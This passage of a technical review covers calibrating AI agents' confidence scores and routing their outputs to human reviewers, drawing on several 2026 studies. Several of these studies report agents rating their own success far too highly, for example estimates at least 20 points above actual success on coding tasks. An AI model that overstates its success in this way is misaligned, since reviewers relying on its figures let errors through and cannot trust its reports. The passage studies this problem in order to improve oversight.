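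Their fault tests provide some evidence on recovery. They simulated a fault, such as a timeout, in 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, automatic retries clear about nine in ten of these faults, so about 2% of calls fail for good. An agent that makes twenty calls would then have a 35% chance of at least one lasting failure. Yet on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the leaderboard for the study, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, so they must have worked around most of these failures. But a timeout is obvious, and an agent is probably much less likely to recover from a wrong figure that looks plausible.

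Some failures happen because the agent skips a step, and a skipped step has no confidence figure. For example, an agent can do everything else perfectly but forget to attach a purchase order.

### Product, minimum and average

Three simple rules turn step figures into one number. They can give very different results:

| Run | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
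| 19 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 100 steps at 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product is exact if each figure is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were, and if later steps can't correct an error. The errors don't have to be independent. In practice, an agent seldom has confirmation that its earlier steps were right. The product also depends on how the software divides up the work. If it logs each of the twenty steps as two, both at 0.95, the product falls from 0.36 to 0.13 although the agent has done nothing differently.

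The *minimum* is the upper limit in the formula above, so it is too high unless the errors coincide almost completely. It doesn't reflect the length of the task, but it can reveal a single weak step.

The *average* is the hardest to defend as a probability of success. It can't be lower than the minimum, so when errors are final it is at least as overconfident as the minimum. It also hides the weak step in the second row.

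These criticisms assume that the step figures are calibrated, but self-ratings often aren't. If the agent often recovers from its mistakes, even the lowest step figure can be too low an estimate for the whole task. An operator with labelled runs doesn't have to choose between the rules, because they can train a model on past outcomes to predict success from the step figures.

### Learning from the whole run

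Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, developed such a model, which they call Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It starts from the token probabilities at every step of a run and reduces them to 48 numbers, or features, of four kinds:

- changes between steps, such as a sudden fall in token probabilities;
- stability within a step, such as how much the token probabilities vary;
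- position, meaning the signals at the first and last steps;
- structure, such as the number of steps and their length.

A logistic regression turns the 48 features into a probability of success. The hidden-state classifier in the question-answering gate is the same kind of model. Training penalises large weights to prevent overfitting. The full version penalises the sum of their squares and keeps all the features. The reduced version penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to zero.

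The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks. SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA are sets of factual questions, some of which require combining several facts. MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) test mathematics and expert knowledge, and GAIA tests general-assistant tasks. The agents used six models that make token probabilities available, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The main results cover three of the benchmarks:

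| Score | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | HLE: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last step's token probabilities | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Average over all steps, after temperature scaling | 0.077 | 0.691 | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.433 | 0.570 |
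| HTC, reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, HTC mainly improved discrimination. Its ECE was only slightly better than that of the temperature-scaled scores.

On HLE, HTC mostly learned that the agent usually fails, which makes its large drop in ECE less impressive. When a score is consistently too high, its Brier score is roughly the squared ECE plus the uncertainty from the base rate. The last step's raw token probabilities had a Brier score of 0.561, so the base-rate uncertainty was 0.561 − 0.686² ≈ 0.09, and the agent must have succeeded on only about 10% of the questions. HTC's own Brier score was 0.090, about what an operator would get by stating 0.10 for every run. Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, and the scaled scores seem to have averaged about 0.54. Platt scaling could have lowered them much further.

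These calibration errors also can't be interpreted very precisely, because the success labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases the researchers checked. The ECE of 0.031 could have been several percentage points higher if human experts had labeled the runs.

HTC's simplicity helps when labels are scarce. With 100 to 400 labelled SimpleQA runs, its error was lower on average and varied much less than that of neural networks and boosted trees. The most useful feature usually came from the first or last step, but the model most often selected features that measure changes between steps. Combining several kinds of features worked better than using any one kind.

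### Moving a calibrator to new tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a calibrator trained on one benchmark works on another. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082. On GPQA, the SimpleQA calibrator had an ECE of 0.304, three times that of one trained on GPQA.

A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its probabilities were much worse calibrated (ECE 0.504 against 0.031). This is probably because success is much rarer on HLE. An operator in this position could keep the ranking and recalibrate the probabilities with a modest number of new labels.

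The researchers also trained a general calibrator on the other seven benchmarks, using no GAIA labels, and then tested it on GAIA.

| Score on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step's token probabilities | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| HTC trained on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| General calibrator, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The general calibrator had the best ECE, which is useful for an operator who has no labels yet. But its Brier score of 0.245 is barely better than the 0.25 that results from stating 0.5 for every run. Training on GAIA itself gave a better ranking and a better Brier score. The general calibrator therefore seems better as a starting point than as a reason to skip review. It also needs token probabilities from every step.

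### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Without token probabilities, an operator can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. Three models each attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same model estimated the probability of success:

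- *before the work*, from the task description and the code;
- *during the work*, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps;
- *after the work*, from the finished patch;
- *after a search for bugs*, with instructions to look for faults in the patch before giving a number.

The estimating agents could read files but not run code or tests.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before (AUROC) | Estimate after (AUROC) | Estimate after bug search (AUROC) |
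|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate was at least 20 points too high. The agents were no better at telling good patches from bad ones after seeing the finished patch. AUROC was slightly higher before the work began for all three models, but with only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

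Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an agent becomes more confident when a patch looks plausible. In one case, a patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book, but it failed. An agent reviewing the patch had given it an 85% chance of success. Another agent, told to look for bugs, found that a different part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%.

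A gate using the ordinary review would have been dangerous, because 72% of the three models' estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher. The bug search reduced that to 45%, but it cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for successful and failed patches almost equally. Platt scaling corrected that model's ordinary estimates far better, giving an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 after the bug search. But Platt scaling can't improve the AUROC of 0.58, and the recalibrated estimates would mostly be close to 0.35. For the other two models, the bug search lowered the estimates for failed patches more than those for successful ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

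Estimates made during a task generally fell as the work went on, whether or not the agent eventually succeeded. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

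The researchers also combined the estimates from before and after the work by taking either the lower or the higher of the two. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the lower estimate was better calibrated (an ECE of 0.32 versus 0.44) but worse at ranking (an AUROC of 0.57 versus 0.68). Both estimates were for the whole task, so this doesn't test the rules for combining estimates from individual steps.

### Better calibration from higher accuracy

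Agents may be at their worst on coding tasks this hard. Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' self-ratings on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer service benchmark. Agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. It also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a task file or on websites that copy the benchmark. The leaderboard reports calibration as 1 minus ECE, and likewise subtracts the Brier score from 1. The table converts both back to ECE and the ordinary Brier score. Its figures come from Princeton's *Provider*, *Benchmark*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* pages. The last column is the Brier score an agent would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every task.

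| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
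| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Gemini Flash's ECE on τ-bench fell by half between versions, probably because the newer version was right more often, not because its self-ratings became more careful. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to about 99% for the older version and 100% for the newer one. On GAIA, the newer version's confidence ratings were much worse than the older version's at separating successes from failures.

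GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 in both calibration and discrimination. On GAIA, its self-ratings were more informative than a constant guess. The best-calibrated agent on the GAIA leaderboard did better, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.80.

The τ-bench values are imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks. The original airline set had 50, but 24 of them contained errors such as wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is rightly confident gets marked wrong and looks overconfident. By Princeton's figures, removing the faulty tasks cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE from 0.44 to 0.23, so an operator should check the labels before concluding that an agent is overconfident. The newest models on the leaderboard date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better.

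### When to add numbers for fields or claims

On τ-bench, a task succeeds only if the final database matches the expected one, so one wrong value can make the agent fail a task it otherwise did correctly. The most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Suppose an airline agent cancels a booking and fills in ten fields. It is 99% likely to be right about each of nine fields, such as the passenger's name and the flight number, but only 60% likely to be right about the refund. If the errors are independent, the whole record is right with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 0.55. The average of the ten probabilities is 0.95, so a gate that released records with an average above 0.9 would release this one, and the customer would often get the wrong refund.

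The overall figure of 0.55 is low enough that a person should review the record, but it doesn't show which field to check. With a number for each field, the reviewer can go straight to the refund. After they confirm or correct it, the probability that the whole record is right rises to about 0.91, even if nobody checks the other nine fields.

Separate probabilities for individual fields are therefore worth adding when a reviewer can check and correct the fields separately, or when an error in one field does much more harm than an error in another. Each important field needs its own calibration check, because good results on thousands of names and dates can hide overconfidence about refunds.

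Long reports can benefit from a probability for each claim. If a research memo makes forty claims and each has a calibrated probability of 0.95, about two will be wrong on average. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the expected number of errors is the sum of each claim's chance of being wrong. The chance that the memo has no errors could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, so a client who needs an error-free memo also needs a probability for the whole memo.

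The overall number also covers problems that don't appear in any single field or claim. A refund can be the right amount for the wrong booking, and a memo can contain only true claims but leave out a fact that would change the decision. Separate numbers for each part are least useful when the parts only work together, as in a software patch, where every line can look reasonable and the program can still fail.

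## When routing needs calibrated numbers: an enterprise framework and a multi-agent audit

Once an agent's task has a single probability of success, operators usually compare it with a threshold to decide whether anyone reviews the work. Sources disagree on whether the probability has to be calibrated first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that it does. If a customer-support model labels messages as billing issues with a confidence of 0.94, the guide considers that number useful only if about 94% of those messages are billing issues. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a routing score only has to put cases in the right order. Much of the disagreement depends on how the operator chooses the threshold.

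### Choosing a threshold by replaying saved runs

Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY) is a framework from the data and evaluation company Scale AI for finding out how much human review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability. Chatrath and colleagues tested it on clinical audits. In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. Sixteen agent systems each audited 750 cases with known answers.

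The threshold applies only after an agent has finished, so changing it doesn't change the agent's work. The researchers could therefore run each agent once, save its answers and confidence figures, and calculate what would have happened under any threshold:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves of 375.
2. On one half, find the threshold that sends the fewest cases to reviewers while the agent and reviewers together reach the target plus five percentage points.
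3. Freeze that threshold and apply it to the other half.
4. Approve it only if the 95% lower bound on reliability in the second half is at least the target.

The extra five points help because a threshold that barely reaches the target on one set of cases will often miss it on the next. Across 31 targets and all 16 systems, 95% of the policies passed the final test with this margin, compared with only 46% without it.

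None of these steps treats the score as a probability. If an agent halved all its confidence figures, the chosen threshold would also halve and the same cases would go to reviewers. The steps require only that raising the threshold does not lower the success rate of the cases that remain above it. Alves and Vermeersch relied on the same property when they chose thresholds from graded answers, so their hidden-state classifier could release the most answers despite poor calibration.

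### The reliability of agents and reviewers together

Let $A(\tau)$ be the automation rate at threshold τ, $s(\tau)$ the agent's success rate on the released cases, and $h(\tau)$ the reviewers' success rate on the rest. The reliability of the whole system is

$$R(\tau)=A(\tau)\,s(\tau)+\bigl(1-A(\tau)\bigr)\,h(\tau).$$

With a target of 76%, 70.4% of Claude Sonnet 5's cases in the second half skipped review, and it was right on 83.7% of those. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so reliability was 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856. GPT-5.4 was almost equally accurate without review but needed more of it:

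| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of released cases | 84% | 78% |
| Reliability with review (lower bound) | 0.856 (0.826) | 0.828 (0.797) |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still meet the target | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter fewer reviews because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The size of the difference also depends on which thresholds were available. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest AUROC (0.71) but needed review on 61.9% of its answers, because none of its confidence values gave a threshold close to the one the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only policy that met the target was to review everything.

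The study used hypothetical reviewers and assumed they would be right 90% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the real rate would change with the threshold, because a good routing score sends reviewers the harder cases. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, met the target by sending 41.6% of cases to review, but only if reviewers got at least 89% of them right. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 cases are hard, and that reviewers are right on 70% of the hard ones and 95% of the others, or 90% overall. If the 416 reviewed cases include all 200 hard ones, reviewers will be right on only (200 × 0.70 + 216 × 0.95)/416 = 83% of the cases they see, which is below the 89% Luna needs to meet the target.

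Averaged over all targets and systems, lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the share of cases sent to review from 53% to 76%. The 76% reliability target was also modest. For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to reviewers. Operators who use the formula should measure reviewers' success rate on the cases the threshold would send them, because their average over all cases could be too high.

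### One threshold for different kinds of case

A score can rank cases fairly well overall and still treat some kinds of case too generously. Across the 16 systems, a "yes" and a "no" had almost the same average confidence but very different accuracy:

| Agent's answer | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.89 | 86% |
| No | 0.89 | 66% |
| Indeterminate, too little data | 0.84 | 54% |
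| Indeterminate, medically ambiguous | 0.80 | 34% |

Chatrath and colleagues use one threshold for all four answers. They defend this by showing that confidence predicts correctness within each group, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.67. But this doesn't show that the same threshold suits every type of answer. The table suggests that the type of answer also helps predict correctness at a given confidence, since a "no" at 0.89 is more than twice as likely to be wrong as a "yes" at 0.89.

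Their comparison supports this. They expected that sending every "indeterminate" answer to review would waste reviewers' time, but on average this policy needed slightly less review than the single threshold (48.9% against 53.0%). They conclude that using both kinds of information would work better than using either alone. One way to do that is to calibrate each type of answer separately. This would lower the "no" scores relative to the "yes" scores and so change which cases go to review, which a single order-preserving mapping can't do.

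### A threshold computed from costs

An organisation that knows the cost of a review and the cost of an error can compute a threshold directly, provided that its scores are calibrated. Let a review cost *r* and a released error cost *e*. Releasing an output that is right with probability *p* costs (1 − *p*)*e* on average. Reviewing it costs *r*, if the reviewer fixes every error. Releasing is cheaper when

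$$(1-p)\,e<r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>1-\frac{r}{e}.$$

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, the threshold is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. At 0.95, one output in twenty is wrong, so the expected cost of an error is $2, the same as a review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold minimises the expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated, and that a constant bias in either direction raises that cost.

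The $40 has to be the cost of the event the score predicts. If the score is the probability that a reviewer accepts the output without modification, then *e* is the average cost of missing a change the reviewer would have made. Many of these changes are only rewording, so *e* could be far below $40, which would lower the threshold.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs. Of these, 400 are of a kind that is right 99% of the time, 300 are of a kind that is right 93% of the time, and 300 are of a kind that is right 80% of the time. The table shows what happens when four scorers use the 0.95 threshold.

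| Scorer | Scores for the three groups | Released | Errors released | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.99, 0.93, 0.80 | 400 | 4 | $1,200 | $160 | $1,360 |
| Overconfident | 0.99, 0.96, 0.90 | 700 | 25 | $600 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Very overconfident | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 | 1,000 | 85 | $0 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| Underconfident | 0.94, 0.85, 0.65 | 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

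With the overconfident scorer, the review bill halves but six times as many errors get through. Using the very overconfident one costs more than reviewing everything. All four scorers rank the groups in the same order, so an operator who set the threshold by replaying labelled outputs would have found the $1,360 policy with any of them. Calibration matters here only because the threshold came from the formula.

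Overconfidence does the most damage when the true probability is far below the threshold. Releasing an output with a 93% chance of being right costs $2.80 on average, only 80 cents more than reviewing it, while releasing one with an 80% chance costs $8.

Some teams tune the threshold even when they have calibrated the scores and know the costs. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for a content-moderation system in which a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. The rule gives a threshold of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. They tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on labelled data and found that the best was usually near 0.5. Their cost formula may explain part of the difference. It adds the cost of an error for each one missed and subtracts the same amount for each one caught, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. With that formula, the threshold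 for calibrated scores would be 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68.

### Models that apply the cost rule themselves

An agent can also decide itself when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. They gave each model an accuracy figure for the type of case and recorded how often it handed the decision to a person. The accuracy at which a model handed over half its decisions ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers estimate that two other models would hand over more than half of their decisions even at 100% accuracy.

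The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimates were too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Good calibration on average is therefore weak evidence that the cost rule will work on a particular task.

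Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work through the cost calculation made its decisions almost perfect when it had the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it made the right decision about 84% of the time, because it had to make up an estimate. Applying the rule seems much easier than getting the probability it requires.

### What an imperfect reviewer does to the threshold

The cost rule assumes that reviewers fix every error. Suppose instead that they catch a share *d* of wrong outputs and spoil a share *b* of right ones. Review then prevents (1 − *p*)*d* errors per output and adds *pb*, so releasing is cheaper when

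$$\bigl[(1-p)\,d-p\,b\bigr]e<r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{d\,e-r}{(d+b)\,e}.$$

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, about the share the doctors caught in the simulation with AI-drafted replies, and never spoil a right output, the threshold falls from 0.95 to (24 − 2)/24 = 0.917. If they also spoil 2% of right outputs, it falls to 0.887.

When reviewers catch fewer errors, fewer outputs are worth the cost of review, so more go out unchecked. In the example with 1,000 outputs, if reviewers catch 60% of errors, the cheapest option is to release the first two groups without review. The total cost rises from $1,360 to $2,560, of which $960 comes from errors that reviewers miss. An operator in this position should probably consider improving the reviews before automating more of them.

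*d* and *b* can also change with the threshold, as with READY's reviewers. The formula is then only a starting point, and the operator has to measure what reviewers do under the chosen policy.

### When the most confident agent speaks next

Some systems use confidence to choose between agents. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory in the US audited one such system in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*. Three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b worked together on 4,181 olympiad-style maths problems. In each round, every agent privately submitted an answer and a confidence figure, and the agent with the highest figure wrote the next public message.

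The agents stated an average confidence of 79% and were right 52% of the time, with an ECE of 0.278. The researchers fitted isotonic regression on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. This cut the ECE to 0.008, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.142. AUROC stayed at 0.72 with either method.

Calibration changed which answers a fixed threshold kept. With the raw scores, a threshold of 0.7 kept 75% of the answers, and 59% of those were right. With the calibrated scores, the same threshold kept 14%, and 91% of those were right. A much higher threshold on the raw scores would have kept nearly the same answers as the calibrated scores did.

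The table shows how often the chosen agent's private answer was right in the original setting and three others. The biology tasks were multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | AUROC | ECE after calibration | Most confident agent chosen | Agent chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, maths | 0.72 | 0.008 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 0.64 | 0.023 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
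| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.54 | 0.008 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, maths | 0.44 | 0.001 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

Choosing the most confident agent did clearly worse than random choice in both Gemma settings. It also did worse for gpt-oss-120b on biology, though Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error for that comparison. The Gemma maths scores had the best ECE after calibration, but their AUROC was only 0.53, so calibration could do little more than bring the scores close to the average accuracy.

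An AUROC above 0.5 didn't guarantee a good choice of speaker either. AUROC compares answers to different problems, so a score can do well just by being lower on hard problems. Choosing a speaker requires comparing answers to the same problem. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the original maths data and got an AUROC of 0.81, but it picked a right answer only 49.9% of the time. Its most useful input was the round number, which is the same for every agent in a round.

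Better selection could not have helped much in the original setting, because the answers from three copies of one model were usually all correct or all wrong. Even a selector that always picked a correct answer when there was one would have succeeded only 54.9% of the time.

The audit also compared the chosen agent's public answer with the private answer it had rated. The two differed in 20.4% of the turns where comparison was possible, so a confidence report that reused the private rating in those turns would have described an answer the agent didn't publish. Most of these differing public answers matched nothing in the earlier discussion.

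### Correcting each agent's confidence separately

Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.90, and agent B is right 75% of the time when it states 0.70. A system that picks the agent with the higher number will pick A. Applying the same order-preserving mapping to both agents can't fix this, because it never moves A's number below B's. A separate mapping for each agent turns A's 0.90 into 0.60 and B's 0.70 into 0.75, so the system picks B.

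Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, describes a way to learn such corrections while the agents work. The method divides each agent's confidence figures into three bands of equal width and tracks the agent's recent accuracy $\hat a$ and average stated confidence $\bar c$ in each band. When an agent has stated confidence *c* and the outcome *o* becomes known (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the updates are

$$\hat a\leftarrow 0.96\,\hat a+0.04\,o,\qquad \bar c\leftarrow 0.96\,\bar c+0.04\,c,$$

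so the last 25 or so outcomes in the band count most. The method multiplies the agent's next confidence figure in that band by $\hat a/\bar c$. If an agent has averaged 0.90 and been right 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.67 and a new 0.90 becomes 0.60. A band with few outcomes borrows from the agent's other bands.

Armstrong proves that making the correction react faster to failures than to successes biases the accuracy estimate. If the estimate moves twice as fast after a failure as after a success, the estimate for an agent that is right 80% of the time will settle at 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 67%.

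Armstrong tested the method on 18 models that wrote programs for the same tasks. The corrected confidence figures served as votes, and the program with the most votes won. On BigCodeBench, the hardest of three programming benchmarks, models with higher average confidence tended to pass fewer tests (a correlation of −0.69). When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident one was right 42% of the time before correction and 63% after. The share of tasks on which the winning program worked rose from 13.9% to 27.9%. It rose from 87.9% to 92.3% on MBPP, an easier benchmark, and didn't clearly change on HumanEval.

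The corrections also adapted to new work. When the models moved from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, ECE was 0.67 for the raw scores, 0.15 for the best of five other updating methods and 0.13 for MARGIN. But when all the methods started on BigCodeBench without any history, four of the other five were better calibrated than MARGIN.

These results depended on feedback about every agent, which automated tests can provide for code. When only the most confident agent's outcome was available after the move to BigCodeBench, MARGIN's ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.47. This is the selective labels problem from the bookkeeping example, with unchosen agents in place of unreviewed entries. Checking a random sample of the unchosen agents' answers would probably help, but Armstrong didn't test that.

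### Which uses need calibrated scores

| Use of the score | Scores that need calibration | Evidence that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold tuned on labelled outputs from the same task | None | A test of the frozen threshold on new labelled outputs |
| Threshold computed from costs | All raw scores | Observed success rates near the threshold |
| Comparison across agents or tasks | All raw scores, separately for each agent or task | Success rates for each agent or task, and a test of the resulting choices |
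| Numbers shown to people | All raw scores | Success rates for each displayed value, on the kind of work the reader sees |

**A tuned threshold** works with token probabilities, self-ratings, agreement rates or a classifier's raw output, as long as they rank outputs well and take enough different values. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) uses token probabilities to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to a more expensive one. It rescales the average log-probability of the tokens so that a score of 0.50 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 22%. Labelled questions could show whether 0.50 is a good threshold, even though a score of 0.50 doesn't mean the answer has an even chance of being right.

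Calibrating a score before setting thresholds does no harm. *When to Trust the Map* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a score for matching reports of car-software vulnerabilities to known attack techniques, then tuned thresholds that divided the matches into automatic confirmation, analyst review and hold. At the strictest setting, 87.8% of the automatically confirmed matches were right. With or without calibration, the operator needs to retest the threshold when the model, prompt or mix of work changes. If the requirement limits released errors, the test should measure them directly.

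A computed threshold can fail completely when applied to raw scores. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) gives the example of a controller that chooses among many ways of preparing an agent's input. With so many options, each has a small probability, so a fixed threshold would mark almost every case as doubtful, including the successful ones.

The evidence has to come from scores near the threshold, because an average such as ECE can hide miscalibration there. Measuring a success rate of about 95% to within two points takes roughly 456 labelled outputs with scores close to 0.95. An operator with that many labels could often tune the threshold instead. A calibrated score is more useful when the cost of an error varies. If an error costs $40 on a small invoice and $400 on a large one, the same score can serve both, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.995. But the higher threshold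 needs its own evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate there is below 0.5% would take about 600 labelled outputs without a single error.

A single review queue for invoices and patient messages compares scores across tasks, even if nobody sees the numbers. Scores can look well calibrated over the whole queue while being too high for messages and too low for invoices, because the errors can cancel out. The operator should therefore check calibration separately for each task, then rank the outputs by expected loss, (1 − *p*)*e*, since a doubtful patient message may matter more than a doubtful invoice. If the scores are used to choose between agents, the operator should finally check that the chosen answers are right more often than random picks on the same questions.

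**A number shown to people** needs calibration because readers will take 0.9 to mean nine times out of ten. This applies to agreement rates and the "confidence" figures attached to prediction sets as much as to self-ratings. With 200 labelled outputs at a displayed value of 0.9, the operator can check that number to within about four percentage points. If reviewers normally see the number, some of those labels should come from reviews where it was hidden, in case it influences their decisions. An operator without enough labels can sort the queue by the raw score without showing it to reviewers.

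## Written specifications: what a confidence field must state

A confidence figure is easier to misread outside the system that produced it, because the evidence about its calibration often isn't included. A written specification can require that evidence to accompany the figure, but some specifications require very little. Bijux's *Agent output expectations (spec)*, for example, requires every agent output to include a confidence between 0 and 1. It doesn't require the agent to report what the number is the probability of or where it came from.

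*MARC* (c4tz, 2026) proposes a much fuller record of how sure an AI system is and what it decided to do next. Its sole author, a developer who uses a pseudonym, published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Version 02 appeared in May 2026 and expired on 4 November, apparently without a successor. The draft is not a standard, so nobody has to follow it, but it addresses some ambiguities that most product documentation ignores.

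### Confidence before and after the answer

MARC has separate fields for two estimates. `pre_capability`, estimated before the system commits to an answer, is how reliably it could handle the request with the resources it has. `post_answer_confidence` is the likelihood that the chosen answer is "correct or acceptable for its intended use". Between the two estimates, the system picks one of seven actions: answer, ask for clarification, retrieve evidence, use a tool, think further, decline, or pass the case to a person.

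A system that conforms to MARC can't copy one estimate into the other field. c4tz cites research by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that committing to an answer can bias a model's confidence in it. Kaddour and colleagues provide weak evidence for the same concern. The coding agents they tested predicted success no better after seeing the finished patch than before the work began.

In one of MARC's examples, a user asks whether a tax deduction is allowed but doesn't name a country or a tax year. The system sets `pre_capability` to 0.33, identifies ambiguity as the main problem and asks for the missing facts. There is no answer yet, so `post_answer_confidence` is empty. The record still includes a coarse confidence band of "low".

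Someone reading the record could think that "low" refers to the clarifying question, even though that question is sensible. MARC therefore also requires a `confidence_target` field to identify what the band applies to. Its value can be the answer, the suitability of answering directly, or the suitability of the chosen action. In the tax example, it is the suitability of answering directly, so the record means that the system should not answer yet.

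### "Correct or acceptable"

The definition of `post_answer_confidence` joins two events that can have different probabilities. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI-drafted replies to patients, 700 were correct and doctors sent 780 unchanged. Another way to read "correct or acceptable" is that at least one of the two has to be true. That was the case for 660 correct replies that doctors sent, 120 wrong ones that they sent and 40 correct ones that they changed or discarded:

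$$\frac{660+120+40}{1000}=0.82.$$

Three systems could therefore report 0.70, 0.78 and 0.82 for the same replies, and all three would arguably follow the definition. `confidence_target` doesn't distinguish them, because its value would be "answer" for all three.

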